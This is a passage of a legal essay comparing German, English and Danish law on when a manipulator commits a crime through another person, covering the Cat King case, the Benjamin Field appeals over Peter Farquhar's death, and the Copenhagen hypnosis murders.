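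R couldn't rely on self-defence, because the victim wasn't attacking anyone, or on necessity, because there was no real danger. He believed there was one, and German law can excuse someone whose act would have been justified if the facts had been as he imagined them. But it never allows anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, however many there are, so the killing would have been unlawful even if the Cat King had existed.

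That left R with a mistake about the law. He wrongly thought that he was allowed to weigh one life against millions. Under section 17 of the code, a mistake about whether an act is wrong removes guilt only if the person couldn't have avoided the mistake. The regional court had found that R could have avoided his, so he was guilty.

Kretschmer points out that if the Cat King had demanded only the destruction of a painting, R should have gone unpunished on the BGH's approach, since anyone may destroy a painting to save lives and R believed lives were at stake. He thinks this can't be right, because a secular legal system shouldn't take account of superstitions at all. He would treat R as someone whose mental state diminished his responsibility without removing it. On either view, R is guilty of what he actually did, and the question is whether H and P can have acted through him.

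### Why the judges still called him a tool

Most German lawyers already accepted that someone who causes another person's unavoidable mistake about the law commits the offence through that person. Koch illustrates this with a professor of criminal law who can't concentrate because a neighbour's child is noisy. The professor tells the child's father that parents still have a legal right to beat their children, which the professor knows is false, and the father beats the child. Koch thinks the father was entitled to rely on the professor, so the father isn't guilty and the professor is the perpetrator.

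The father is a competent adult and an innocent agent. If a stranger in a bar had given him the same advice, he would presumably have been guilty, because he should have checked it. So the verdict on the same man and the same act can change with the person influencing him, much as the relative view predicts. But it changes because people may reasonably trust the authority of a law professor. That authority depends on credentials rather than ability, so the advice of a brilliant stranger without them wouldn't excuse the father. Koch adds that it is almost impossible to make an unavoidable mistake about the law for the most basic crimes, so nobody may rely on a professor's word that murder is legal.

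R's mistake was avoidable, so the judges had to decide whether H and P could still be perpetrators. They called this an open question of evaluation that avoidability alone couldn't settle. Someone who makes such a mistake doesn't see that he is doing wrong, even if he could have avoided it. Koch agrees with the decision and says that the law's judgments no longer reached R, whether or not other people could have avoided his mistake.

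The judges therefore asked who had actual control. They said the answer depends on the kind and extent of the mistake and the intensity of the influence. A person is a perpetrator at least when he deliberately creates the mistake and uses it to set off and steer the killing, so that the mistaken person looks like a tool, even if that person is also guilty.

H and P met this description. They had created R's delusion and knowingly used it to steer the planning of the crime. They had also exploited the close relationships between the three, so that R could hardly escape their influence. His mistake was also fundamental, since it made him think that a murder was his duty. The uncle in the 2023 case did much less. He never disguised the fact that the act was wrong, and he left the timing to the boy.

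R is hard to distinguish from the assassin in Erkens's example, whose persuader promised him paradise, because both men kill for a religious fiction. One difference may be that the assassin needn't think the killing is permitted, only that it will be rewarded. If he does think it is God's command, the difference has to lie in the months of rituals, oaths and dependence that R went through, and the distinction then rests mainly on the intensity of the influence.

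As in the nephew's case, it mattered in practice whether H and P were classed as perpetrators or inciters. German law treats a killing as murder if, for example, the killer acts treacherously or from base motives. Nobody could prove that H and P had intended R to attack treacherously. As perpetrators they were guilty of attempted murder anyway, because their own motives were base. Kretschmer explains that as inciters they would have been guilty only of incitement to manslaughter under the BGH's own case law. The judges may therefore have had some reason to prefer the finding of control.

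### Can a guilty person be someone else's instrument?

R became the standard example of a tool who is himself guilty, and H and P became the standard example of the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator". According to Koch, the BGH first accepted this idea in this case.

Its opponents rely on the German principle of responsibility. A person who is fully responsible for an offence acts freely in the eyes of the law, so he can't be someone else's tool, and anyone in the background is an inciter or a helper. This resembles Hart and Honoré's view of intervening acts. Kretschmer supports the principle and would apply it to R as well. He argues that it gives courts a clear line, because they can tell from the code who is responsible, whereas "intensity of influence" can mean almost anything. He adds that inciters in Germany face the same range of sentences as perpetrators, and he asks what will be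 left for incitement if courts keep widening indirect perpetration.

The usual reply is that two people can share control and responsibility, as partners in a robbery do. Kretschmer answers that partners are equals, whereas indirect perpetration requires one person to be above the other. If control has moved to the person above, the person below no longer has it.

Kretschmer's answer works only if a person can't be both controlled and responsible, which isn't obvious. Suppose a security guard doesn't ask for identification and opens a vault for a thief in a fake uniform. The thief has steered the guard, but the guard's employer can still blame him for not checking. Similarly, it makes sense to say both that H and P directed R's act and that R should have refused. These claims are compatible because R's guilt depends on what the law could expect of him, while H and P's control depends on what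 they did to him.

The objection about certainty is harder to answer. Some German scholars warn of a chain reaction in which each exception to the principle leads to another. Koch supports the Cat King decision but tries to stop this early. In one of his examples, a man knows that a killer is lying in wait for him and sends an enemy to the spot instead. In the twilight, the killer mistakes the enemy for him and shoots. Many scholars would call the man who sent the enemy a perpetrator behind the perpetrator. Koch disagrees because the killer had already decided on his own to kill a human being. In another example, someone tells a man with no eye for art that a neighbour's Kandinsky is worthless daubing and gets him to destroy it. Most scholars say the liar was in control because only he knew how much harm the act would do. Koch considers the liar an inciter because the other man knew he was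 destroying someone else's property.

Koch seems to hold that a guilty person is an instrument only if someone has hidden from him that he is doing wrong. Hiding how great the wrong is, or who will suffer it, isn't enough. But with children he sides with Roxin and treats everyone under 14 as an instrument, in the interest of legal certainty. The two positions are compatible if legal incapacity and being steered are separate ways of becoming an instrument. In the nephew's case, however, the BGH gave up the view that legal incapacity is enough.

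### How much did R's own weakness matter?

The judgment describes R as easily influenced and limited in his critical judgment, and says he tried to believe H because he loved her. That description and the order for a psychiatric hospital make him a poor example of a competent adult. His weakness isn't one of the two criteria the judges named, but it matters indirectly, because an influence that another officer would have dismissed could be intense for R, and the judges considered how hard it was for him to escape.

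The Cat King case is compatible with both the threshold view and the relative view. A defender of the threshold view can say that the tricks worked because R was close to the fixed level. A defender of the relative view can say that the judges looked at what happened between three particular people. H and P didn't try the same story on a healthy, unattached officer, so the case can't show whether such a person would have been their tool.

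The Cat King case gives even less support to the idea that being much better at reasoning makes someone a perpetrator. When R raised the commandment against killing, H and P gave him a crude answer that a theology student could have refuted. R's own reasoning wasn't bad. If a monster really would kill millions unless one person died, many philosophers would at least hesitate before telling him to let the millions die. False premises led him astray, and H's hold on him kept him from questioning them. The case therefore combines ignorance with an emotional hold. An adviser as clever as the persuaders, which is the remedy for a capability gap, might not have helped, because R would have had to be willing to listen.

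### Commanders and replaceable soldiers

In 1994, six years later, the BGH went further and recognised indirect perpetration through people who hadn't been deceived or coerced. The case concerned members of East Germany's leadership who were responsible for the killing of refugees by border guards (BGHSt 40, 218). The regional court had convicted the leaders of incitement, and the prosecutors had argued that leaders and guards were joint perpetrators. The BGH decided that the leaders had killed through the guards, even though the guards were fully responsible for what they did.

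Its reasoning, which Kretschmer quotes, is that some organisations run by fixed procedures, so if someone at the top uses one, his contribution leads almost automatically to the crime he wants. He knows that the person at the bottom still has to decide to break the law, but that this won't be an obstacle. Scholars call this control through an organisation. They usually require that the person at the top can give orders within a hierarchy, that the people who carry them out are replaceable, and that the organisation acts outside the law. Some also require that its members are unusually ready to commit the crime.

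In 2009 Peru's supreme court convicted the former president Alberto Fujimori on this theory. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, also allows for it. The article covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", so the person used as an instrument can also be guilty. The wording isn't limited to organisations, so it would cover someone in R's position if the crime were one of those in the treaty.

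The theory also gives legal form to the judgment Capps took from the debate about Truman, that a leader can commit a massacre that his pilots carried out knowingly. But Kretschmer objects to the BGH extending the theory to ordinary businesses. Members of the mafia or servants of a dictator adapt and obey out of fear, whereas a carmaker's employee can refuse to break the law, and employment law will protect him if his boss retaliates. Kretschmer thinks courts could convict even dictators of incitement and reflect their greater responsibility in the sentence.

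Near-certain success counts for more here than it did in Kadish's account of accomplices, but that doesn't make a very successful persuader a principal. A general's success is nearly certain because he controls an organisation. He doesn't need to win over any particular soldier, because another will take the place of one who refuses. A persuader who approaches 100 strangers and convinces 99 of them also has plenty of replaceable people, but has no command over them.

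### When a decision to die isn't free

The Cat King criteria also apply when the instrument harms only himself. In three recent decisions, the BGH has held that someone's suicide or attempted suicide can be treated as a killing by another person only if the decision to die was not free and the other person, knowing this or at least accepting that it might be so, had actual control.

The decision of October 2023 concerned a man of 77 who was severely depressed and emotionally dependent on a much younger partner. The partner lived off the man's money until little was left, then insulted and beat him, cut him off from his relatives and monitored his phone. One night the partner called him and pressured him for more than eight hours, until the man saw no other way out and tried to kill himself. He survived. The BGH upheld the partner's conviction for attempted manslaughter committed through the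 victim. It held that control can come from superior knowledge or superior will, and that the person in the background need not have caused the weakness he exploits.

Superior will is an important addition, because the older man wasn't wrong about what the act would do. But it has little to do with ability. The partner's power came from isolation, threats and the older man's attachment to him rather than from better arguments, and he would have had the same power if he had been the less intelligent man.

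In BGH (2025), decided on 29 January (4 StR 265/24), the defendant was a psychiatrist who assisted suicides for a fee. A man with schizophrenia and depression came to him, convinced that he was going blind, although surgeons had largely restored his sight. The psychiatrist thought the man was exaggerating his symptoms and knew that illness was shaping his decision to die, but certified that the man's judgment was intact. The psychiatrist then prepared everything and left only the last step to the patient. The regional court sentenced the psychiatrist to three years in prison for manslaughter.

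The BGH upheld the conviction but stressed that an unfree decision doesn't turn every contribution by someone else into a killing. The psychiatrist had control because he organised the whole process, had medical skills that the patient lacked, and could have stopped it at any time. The judges also mention a "responsibility gap" between the two men, which the psychiatrist knew about. In the judgment, this gap results from the patient's illness and would have existed between him and any healthy adult, so it doesn't reflect the relative view, even though the phrase sounds like it. The psychiatrist hadn't talked the patient into anything, and his training mattered because it allowed him to do things that the patient couldn't have done alone.

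The defendant in BGH (2025), decided on 14 August (5 StR 520/24), was a retired doctor who had helped a 37-year-old woman with bipolar disorder in two suicide attempts, about three weeks apart. The regional court acquitted him over the first, which she survived, because it couldn't be sure that her decision had been unfree. She spent most of the time between the attempts in a psychiatric ward and changed her mind repeatedly, sometimes within minutes. She was also afraid that the second attempt would fail too. The doctor promised that this time he would make sure she died, if necessary by giving her something more, but he never intended to do so. She died on the day she left the ward, and the court sentenced him to three years for manslaughter.

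The BGH upheld this because of three combined defects: her depression distorted her view of her life and her chances of treatment, her wish to die wasn't settled, and the false promise had removed one of her main reasons for holding back. It also said that whether a decision is free is a legal evaluation for judges, though they need medical experts to establish the facts.

Of the three defects, the doctor's false promise is the most interesting for competent adults. The woman knew that she would die, so the lie affected only her reasons, like the wife's lie in the 1985 case. The judges cited that case and counted the lie against the freedom of the woman's decision. But they didn't have to decide whether such a lie would be enough if the person were healthy and determined. English judges faced a related question in the Field case.

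The judges said that outside influence can count against freedom if it is likely to impair a reflective decision that fits the person's own view of themselves, whether through coercion, threats, deception "or in another way". A defender of the relative view could argue that those last words cover superior argument, since an adult who can't see through an argument because it is far beyond them perhaps hasn't really reflected on it. But the 2023 decision refers to other forms of "improper" influence, and it isn't clear what would be improper about an honest argument, however clever. The BGH also says that judges must take the relevant defects from the code, which doesn't include being outargued.

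Even if a court accepted superior argument as a defect, someone argued into killing another person might still be guilty. Attempting suicide isn't a crime, so judges can find that a decision to die was unfree without having to acquit the person who made it.

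## The Field case: does a persuader's hidden purpose make an adult's choice unfree?

English courts approach this question through *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy gave a syringe of heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had to decide when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if someone else freely takes the drug and dies. Lord Bingham answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

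The prosecution had relied on an 1861 statute against poisoning. A person can break it by administering a noxious substance to someone, by causing a third person to administer it, or by causing the victim to take it. David Perry, the prosecution's barrister, conceded that he couldn't win on the other two grounds if he couldn't show that Kennedy had administered the heroin. The word "administered" also troubled the judges in *R v Michael*. They treated a five-year-old's act as Catherine Michael's own, but the Lords refused to treat an adult's injection as Kennedy's.

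In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal quoted Lord Bingham's reasons at length. He wrote that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings". If such an adult makes a voluntary and informed decision, he reasoned, nobody else has caused it. He took the words "free, deliberate and informed" from Hart and Honoré, and an illustration from Glanville Williams, the scholar who defended the doctrine of innocent agency in 1992. Williams imagined giving someone reasons to act, urging him on, and telling him that he will benefit or that it is his duty. These efforts may make him much more likely to act, Williams wrote, but they don't cause him to act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

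This is hard to reconcile with the relative view, since Williams was considering very effective persuaders and still denied that they cause what other people do. But Lord Bingham also listed exceptions: the young, people who aren't fully responsible for their actions, the vulnerable, and people acting under duress, necessity, deception or mistake. The courts in Benjamin Field's case had to decide how far the deception exception extends.

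*Kennedy* was already an odd source for a general rule about free choice. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, points out that the dead man was an addict craving his next dose. Philosophers often use such a person as their standard example of someone who isn't acting freely. But Kennedy had put no pressure on him, and the prosecution hadn't relied on any of the exceptions. In this area of law, "free" seems to mean mainly free from interference by other people.

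### Peter Farquhar and Benjamin Field

Peter Farquhar was a novelist and retired English teacher who still lectured at the University of Buckingham. He lived in the village of Maids Moreton, was healthy and mentally sharp, and kept detailed journals. He was gay and a devout Christian, found it hard to reconcile the two, and had been celibate all his adult life. He had many friends but was lonely.

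Field was a student in his early twenties when he met Farquhar in 2012. He pretended to share Farquhar's interests and beliefs, moved in with him in 2013, and the next year proposed a "betrothal ceremony". Farquhar thought they loved each other and changed his will to leave Field a large inheritance. Field wrote in one of his notes that he had moved in with Farquhar "so he could die".

From at least January to the end of September 2015, Field secretly gave Farquhar sedatives and hallucinogens, often in food or drink. He also hid and moved objects around the house to make Farquhar doubt his own mind. Farquhar seemed to be developing dementia or some other illness, while Field told other people that Farquhar was drinking too much and becoming suicidal. Field recorded the doses in a diary, and they broadly matched the symptoms Farquhar described in his journal. Field had considered getting Farquhar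 to kill himself, but noted that "he suicides not". The prosecution's case was that Field then decided to make Farquhar's death look like an alcoholic's.

On the night of 25 October 2015, Farquhar drank a large amount of very strong whisky that Field had made available. His cleaner found him dead on the sofa the next morning. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, his blood alcohol was 3.6 times the legal limit for driving. The first pathologist attributed the death to alcohol alone, and Field inherited from Farquhar.

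Shortly before Farquhar's death, Field had also begun a relationship with a neighbour, Anne Moore-Martin, a retired teacher of 83. He wrote messages on her mirrors and persuaded her that they came from God. When she fell ill in 2017, her niece became suspicious of Field and went to the police, who looked again at Farquhar's death. A second post-mortem found Dalmane, a sedative that a doctor had prescribed to Farquhar for insomnia. The amount was consistent with a normal dose, but alcohol and Dalmane strengthen each other's effects, and together they can make someone so deeply unconscious that they stop getting enough air. No direct evidence showed whether Farquhar took the sedative himself or Field slipped it to him.

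### The trial and the weak swimmer

At the 2019 trial, prosecutors said that Field had been with Farquhar that night and had killed him by giving him drink or Dalmane, by smothering him, or by some combination of these. Field admitted the frauds, the drugging and years of lying, but denied murder. He said he had left the whisky out as a temptation and a test, and had gone before Farquhar drank any. The judge told the jurors that leaving a bottle out wouldn't be enough for murder.

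But if Field had given Farquhar the drink in person, meaning to kill him, the jurors could find that this caused the death even though Farquhar had agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jurors asked the judge to explain this, particularly what would follow if the two men had been drinking together. The judge replied that if Farquhar had known of the plan, his own decision to drink would have been the only legal cause of his death, and Field would not be guilty. If Farquhar hadn't known, they could find that Field had caused it.

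A jury convicted Field of murder on 9 August 2019. He received a life sentence, with a minimum term of 36 years according to *Ex-church warden has murder conviction quashed at Court of Appeal* (Parke, 2026).

For the whisky, then, the verdict depended on Field's hidden purpose. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and liked it, but he didn't know what Field hoped it would do.

On appeal, Field's barrister, David Jeremy, argued that Farquhar's voluntary drinking was an intervening act, but accepted that a hidden intention can sometimes matter. He gave the example of someone who encourages a weak swimmer into the water by falsely promising to help if the swimmer gets into difficulty. If nobody helps and the swimmer drowns, the person who made the promise could be guilty of homicide, because their secret intention made the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believed.

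In *Field v Regina* (2021), the three Court of Appeal judges built much of their decision on this concession. They reasoned that Farquhar believed he was drinking with someone who loved him and would look after him. As the whisky and the sedative took effect, he became less able to look after himself, and Field would at best have stood by. They concluded that Farquhar had been lured into danger like the swimmer, and that Field's secret purpose had "changed the nature of the act". In their view, Farquhar's decision to drink wasn't informed, so they upheld the conviction.

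The comparison is partly right, since drinking until you pass out is more dangerous if the only other person in the house won't call an ambulance. But the swimmer goes into the water because of the promise, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that people don't usually choose their drinking companions as emergency help. Farquhar was not mistaken about the whisky itself. He would no doubt have refused a drink from a man he knew wanted him dead, but more likely because he wouldn't have enjoyed the man's company than because he was relying on him for help.

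The judges also seem to have hesitated over whether they or the jury should decide this question. In their draft judgment they treated it as a rule of law, writing that if Field meant to kill Farquhar and Farquhar didn't know, the drinking "could not be" free, voluntary and informed. In the final version they wrote instead that the jury had to be sure it was not free, voluntary and informed. That made it a question of fact for the jurors, who had never been asked about it in those terms.

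### Why the Court of Appeal changed its mind

In 2022 a different panel of appeal judges refused to reopen the case. Field then went to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts. It referred the conviction in August 2025. On 16 April 2026 the Court of Appeal disagreed with its earlier decision and found the conviction unsafe.

The new judges saw no legally important difference between Field handing over whisky and Kennedy handing over heroin. Field had deceived Farquhar ruthlessly, but they found no evidence that he had deceived him "with the result that he drank the whisky". Farquhar often drank whisky, and nothing suggested that he thought it was dangerous that night or that he was relying on Field to rescue him. The judges therefore treated the years of lying as background to his decision to drink. The trial judge hadn't asked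 the jurors whether the lies were more closely linked to that decision.

That goes slightly too far if it means the deception made no difference to what happened. Without it, Field wouldn't have been living in the house, and Farquhar presumably wouldn't have accepted a drink from him. But if a decision were uninformed whenever the person lacked a fact that would have changed their mind, very few decisions would be informed. Erkens raised the same difficulty about the man who kills himself over a lie about his football club. The judges answered, in effect, that the lie has to affect the decision through what the person believes about the act or its dangers. The lie in the swimmer's case still meets that requirement.

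They had a second reason, which would have applied even if their predecessors had been right about the swimmer. If Field's secret could turn drinking whisky into a different and more dangerous act, the jurors should have had to decide whether it had done so. But the trial judge told them that they could convict "even if" Farquhar agreed to drink. They therefore did not have to decide this, although the verdict depended on it once they had rejected Field's story about leaving the bottle.

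The words "and/or" were a third problem. Jurors could have convicted because they thought Field had smothered Farquhar, although no pathologist had found evidence of that. They could also have convicted because of the Dalmane, without deciding how Farquhar came to take it. Perry, who had made the concession in *Kennedy* and now represented the prosecution again, argued that Field must have given it to him secretly. The judges agreed that this would be a "perfectly straightforward" way to charge murder if the prosecution could prove it. Farquhar wouldn't have decided to take the sedative, and his decision to drink the whisky wouldn't have been fully informed, because the hidden drug made it much more dangerous.

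An adult can be informed in law while badly misjudging a danger, as long as nobody has concealed the facts that create it. Neither Farquhar nor the man in *Kennedy* expected to die, but each knew what he was taking, and the judges considered that enough. If Field hid a sedative from Farquhar, however, Farquhar was mistaken about what was in his body, and he is in roughly the position of the nurse whom Catherine Michael told that the laudanum was medicine.

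The commission had suggested borrowing from the law of sexual offences, where judges have long had to decide which lies make consent invalid. The appeal judges declined because they doubted those cases were consistent with each other.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The appeal judges ordered a retrial but also allowed the prosecution to appeal, because two of their court's decisions now conflicted. The UK Supreme Court's official case summary, *R v Field* (2026), lists three questions: whether the trial judge's directions were right, whether the Court of Appeal applied *Kennedy* correctly, and whether the Supreme Court should reconsider *Kennedy*. The justices heard the arguments on 13 October 2026.

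News of the result came on 2 December, in reports such as BRFM's *Man jailed for murder to face retrial after conviction ruled 'unsafe'*. All five justices dismissed the prosecution's appeal, with Lord Leggatt giving the judgment. According to Scottish Legal News, the court held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a person's decision to drink alcohol or take a drug isn't legally uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to kill them. The trial judge had therefore misdirected the jury. Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar* confirms that another jury will now hear the case.

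In English law, a persuader's hidden purpose doesn't by itself turn a competent adult's act into the persuader's act, at least where the adult chooses to drink or take a drug. This answers an argument that looked promising for the relative view: that a listener who takes a persuader for a friend has a disadvantage that a chess player facing a known opponent does not, and that this disadvantage alone makes the listener's choice uninformed.

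The ruling doesn't establish that Field is innocent. A new jury could still convict him if it were sure, for example, that he had secretly given Farquhar the Dalmane, intending him to drink and die. The ruling's rule about secret intentions also doesn't settle whether years of manipulation can make a choice unfree. In the Court of Appeal in 2026, the parties argued about whether Farquhar's decision was "informed". The prosecution didn't rely on the word "free", although Farquhar had spent most of his last year drugged and doubting his sanity.

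That question will come back. One reason the Court of Appeal gave for the Supreme Court to look at *Kennedy* was recent homicide prosecutions in which someone had killed themselves after a long period of domestic abuse. Three organisations concerned with such deaths and with violence against women, Advocacy After Fatal Domestic Abuse, the Centre for Women's Justice and Project Resist, made written submissions to the justices. Edwards writes in *Domestic abuse-induced suicide* that suicides following abuse now outnumber domestic homicides.

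In October 2023, Germany's BGH ruled on a similar case, in which a man drove his much older partner to attempt suicide. The BGH could consider the whole relationship because it was asking who had actual control. An English court asks whether one decision was free, deliberate and informed, so what led up to the decision matters only if it affected one of those qualities. The facts also differ. The German victim gave in to hours of pressure, but there was no evidence of similar pressure on the night Farquhar drank the whisky.

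### Wallace and the argument over free choices

*R v Wallace* (2018) is the English decision that most clearly allows an earlier wrongdoer to be held responsible when the victim makes a considered choice to die. A woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept, wanting to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain, permanent disfigurement and a worsening disability. He moved to a medical facility in Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia. Doctors established that he was of sound mind, that his request was voluntary, well considered and lasting, and that nothing could relieve his suffering. They gave him a lethal injection.

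Prosecutors charged the woman with murder. The trial judge stopped that charge, but the Court of Appeal, which treated the death as a suicide, ruled that it should go to a jury. The jurors had to decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable, at the time of the attack, that the man would kill himself because of his injuries. They did not convict her of murder, but she received a life sentence with a minimum of 12 years for the attack.

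Andrew Simester, a criminal law scholar, thinks the court went wrong in *Wallace* and again in the first Field appeal. He made the argument about *Wallace* with G. R. Sullivan in 2019 and extended it to Field in a 2024 essay, "Free, Deliberate and Informed?". As the Court of Appeal summarises it, the criticism is that the lower court had no power to depart from *Kennedy*, and that the principle in *Kennedy* is worth keeping because it stops the criminal law from holding people responsible for acts that aren't truly theirs. On this view, if someone encourages another person's crime, the law should convict him as an accomplice, not as if he had done the act himself. A leading textbook, *Smith, Hogan and Ormerod's Criminal Law*, makes similar criticisms.

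The Supreme Court's decision bears out the first part of the criticism as far as Field is concerned. The second part has an awkward consequence that Lord Bingham had already spelled out in *Kennedy*. Someone who harms only himself commits no crime, so no one else can be an accomplice. England does punish encouraging suicide, but that offence hardly fits a case where the man who died thought he was just having a drink. If Farquhar's decision was free, deliberate and informed, and the sedative was his own doing, then Field isn't guilty of homicide, even though he meant to kill Farquhar and Farquhar died.

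This gap does not exist when a persuader talks an adult into killing somebody else, since both can then be convicted of murder. English judges therefore have much less reason to stretch causation than they had in Field's case, where a man had schemed for years to bring about a death. If they called a sane killer an innocent agent, they would be acquitting someone who knowingly killed, without making the persuader any easier to convict.

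The prosecution replied to Simester that causation isn't one fixed idea. Perry quoted Lord Bingham himself, who had warned against applying it without regard to context, and a 2013 Supreme Court decision to the same effect. He asked the appeal judges to consider the depravity of what Field had done, but they weren't persuaded that it could make a decision to drink whisky any less voluntary.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* attacks the test more thoroughly. It mainly argues that judges don't decide cases by asking whether the later act was free, deliberate and informed, even when they say they do. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. Her refusal was carefully considered, but the court still held that the attacker had caused her death. In *Roberts*, the court suggested that a victim's reaction could break the chain of causation if it was "daft"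 enough, although a panicked, foolish reaction is less deliberate than a careful one. When police officers shot at a gunman and killed the hostage he was using as a shield, a criminal court held the gunman responsible for the death, while a civil court held the police negligent. The officers' shots can hardly have been involuntary for the first court and voluntary for the second.

The article proposes that judges weigh factors including whether the outcome was foreseeable, whether the defendant intended it, and whether he had put the other person in a position where they had to react somehow. The last factor separates *Blaue* from *Kennedy*, because the stabbed woman had to accept or refuse treatment, whereas the man with the syringe could have put it down. It also helps explain *Wallace*, where the attacker left her victim with only bad choices, although he took much longer to choose than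 the woman in *Blaue*.

The test's defenders can answer that a list of factors is less predictable, which matters when the charge is murder. They can also accept some of the awkward cases as exceptions, since a victim who reacts to an attack isn't "free" in the ordinary sense, and police officers under fire may not be either. But the more often judges have to explain that a deliberate act wasn't really free, the less their decisions depend on the test itself.

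The choice between these approaches could matter a great deal for a persuader. The article expressly leaves open whether someone who manipulates another person "into self-harming or into harming others" can be causally responsible for the result. Under the *Kennedy* test, manipulation counts only if it takes away freedom, deliberation or information. Judges who weighed several factors instead could count manipulation directly, along with the intention behind it. The article still calls the trial judge's direction in Field "surprising", so one can reject the *Kennedy* test without accepting that a hidden intention makes a drink a different drink.

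### Was Field simply better at it?

Field knew things that Farquhar didn't, and Farquhar was in love with him. It is less clear that Field was more capable than Farquhar. Farquhar was a novelist and university lecturer, and Field was a student more than forty years younger. Nothing in the facts suggests that Field could out-reason him on an ordinary subject.

Field was good at handling people. At the trial he accepted that he was a "snake talker", and he prided himself on getting people to do what he wanted without asking them directly. This skill is close to one part of a capability gap, the ability to model another person. But some of his apparent insight came from access to Farquhar's journals. He copied out large parts of them, and anyone who has read a lonely man's private diary will seem to understand him unusually well.

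His dealings with Moore-Martin give a better idea of which advantage mattered most. In late 2016 she went to change her will in his favour and happened to choose the law firm that Farquhar had used. The solicitor became suspicious and told her that Field had inherited from Farquhar, and she changed her mind. Field then increased his efforts, and in December she changed the will after all, although she later told the police that she had felt uncomfortable about it. If ignorance had been her main weakness, this warning from an independent adviser should have protected her for longer. Her attachment to Field, and perhaps her belief that God was writing on her mirrors, explain the outcome better than any superiority in argument.

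The Court of Appeal did not treat Field's skill as relevant in itself in either of its two main judgments. In 2021 the judges said that he had "manipulated and encouraged" Farquhar into danger, but they considered Farquhar's decision uninformed because he falsely believed that a loving partner was there to look after him. Their reasoning would apply equally to a clumsy liar with the same secret. In 2026 the judges asked what Farquhar knew about the whisky and whether the deception had led him to drink it. The Supreme Court's additional holding concerns what a supplier intends and applies regardless of the supplier's skill.

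Suppose Field had used the same skill openly, telling Farquhar that he wanted him dead, arguing that Farquhar would be better off dead, and convincing him. That would not have been murder even under the trial judge's answer to the jury, which was the direction most favourable to the prosecution at any stage of the case and which the higher courts rejected for going too far. The judge had said that if Farquhar drank knowing that the drink was meant to kill him, his decision was the only cause of his death and Field was not guilty.

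A future court might still decide that long manipulation can make a choice unfree, but this wouldn't necessarily support the relative view. Drugs, isolation and constant self-doubt can reduce a person's abilities below the level the law requires of everyone. If they did this to Farquhar, he couldn't have decided freely whoever offered him the whisky, as the threshold view predicts. To support the relative view, the evidence would have to show that he could have decided freely if a friend had poured the drink but not when Field did. Love or fear could easily produce that difference, even if Field wasn't the better reasoner.

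Lord Bingham's phrase "the vulnerable" is probably the most promising one in these cases for the relative view, since he didn't define it and people are often vulnerable to one person in particular. The Court of Appeal adopted as fact that Field recognised Farquhar's vulnerability and "ruthlessly exploited" it, but concluded that none of the exceptions in *Kennedy*, as they stand, covered Farquhar. It noted that he wasn't an alcoholic, and so had no addiction that might have made him less able to decide freely about whisky. An addiction would have been present whoever offered him the drink. Field had looked for and used Farquhar's loneliness, but that weakness did not stop Farquhar from being an autonomous adult in law.

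## The Copenhagen hypnosis murders and the trial of Patricia Hearst

On the morning of 29 March 1951, a 28-year-old Dane named Palle Hardrup walked into a bank in Copenhagen wearing overalls and ski goggles. He fired a shot into the ceiling and told the staff to fill his bag with money. When the cashier hesitated, Hardrup shot him and then the branch manager, killing both. He cycled to a nearby street and sat down in a stairwell, where the police found him calm. He admitted everything but said that a guardian spirit had made him do it. Lindblad discusses these events with Frederik Strand, the head of the Danish Police Museum, in *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast from Denmark's National Museum.

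The next day an older friend of Hardrup's, Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, rang the police to say that the bicycle was his. The two had shared a cell in Horsens State Prison, where both were serving sentences for collaborating with the German occupiers. In early 1952 Hardrup changed his account and said that the guardian spirit was really Nielsen, who had hypnotised him.

Unlike Peter Farquhar, who had no idea what Field hoped the whisky would do, Hardrup knew that he was robbing a bank. Patricia Hearst also knew what she was doing when she took part in a bank robbery in San Francisco in 1974. In Hardrup's and Hearst's cases, the claim was that someone else had taken over the defendant's will.

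### The guardian spirit

In *A book review of Reiter, P.J. M.D., Antisocial or criminal acts* (1960), Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, retells the story that Hardrup eventually gave. Paul Reiter was a Danish psychiatrist who had examined Hardrup and written a book about him.

Hardrup was depressed and disillusioned when he met Nielsen, who claimed to know about the occult. They practised yoga and hypnosis together for years. In one session Nielsen went into a trance, and a spirit called X seemed to speak through him. X told Hardrup that this was his last reincarnation and that he would be damned for ever if he disobeyed. Hardrup gave Nielsen his watch, dropped his other friends and became a vegetarian, so Nielsen got a double ration of meat. Hardrup rehearsed crimes while in a trance, including the murder of his mother. He was taught that ordinary morality didn't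 bind him because his mission was to unite Scandinavia.

After prison, Hardrup married a woman Nielsen had picked out and turned over most of his wages to him. The mission required money for an armed group, so Hardrup robbed a bank in 1950 and gave Nielsen the proceeds. The killings happened when Hardrup attempted a second bank robbery.

Much of this resembles the Cat King case. Like the police officer there, Hardrup had false beliefs about his reasons but not about what he was doing.

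The psychiatrists disagreed about what was wrong with Hardrup. The police psychiatrist, Max Schmidt, first diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. After Hardrup gave a new account, a second examination concluded that he wasn't schizophrenic and that Nielsen had influenced him, partly through hypnosis. Reiter thought Nielsen had used hypnosis to create a second personality in Hardrup, making him a "useful tool". Nielsen admitted hypnotizing Hardrup but said he had never used hypnosis to bring about a robbery and wasn't capable of doing so. He accepted only moral responsibility, because he had told Hardrup that the political party they were founding needed money. At the trial, police officers stood between the two men in case Nielsen could still control Hardrup with a look.

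### What the Danish courts decided

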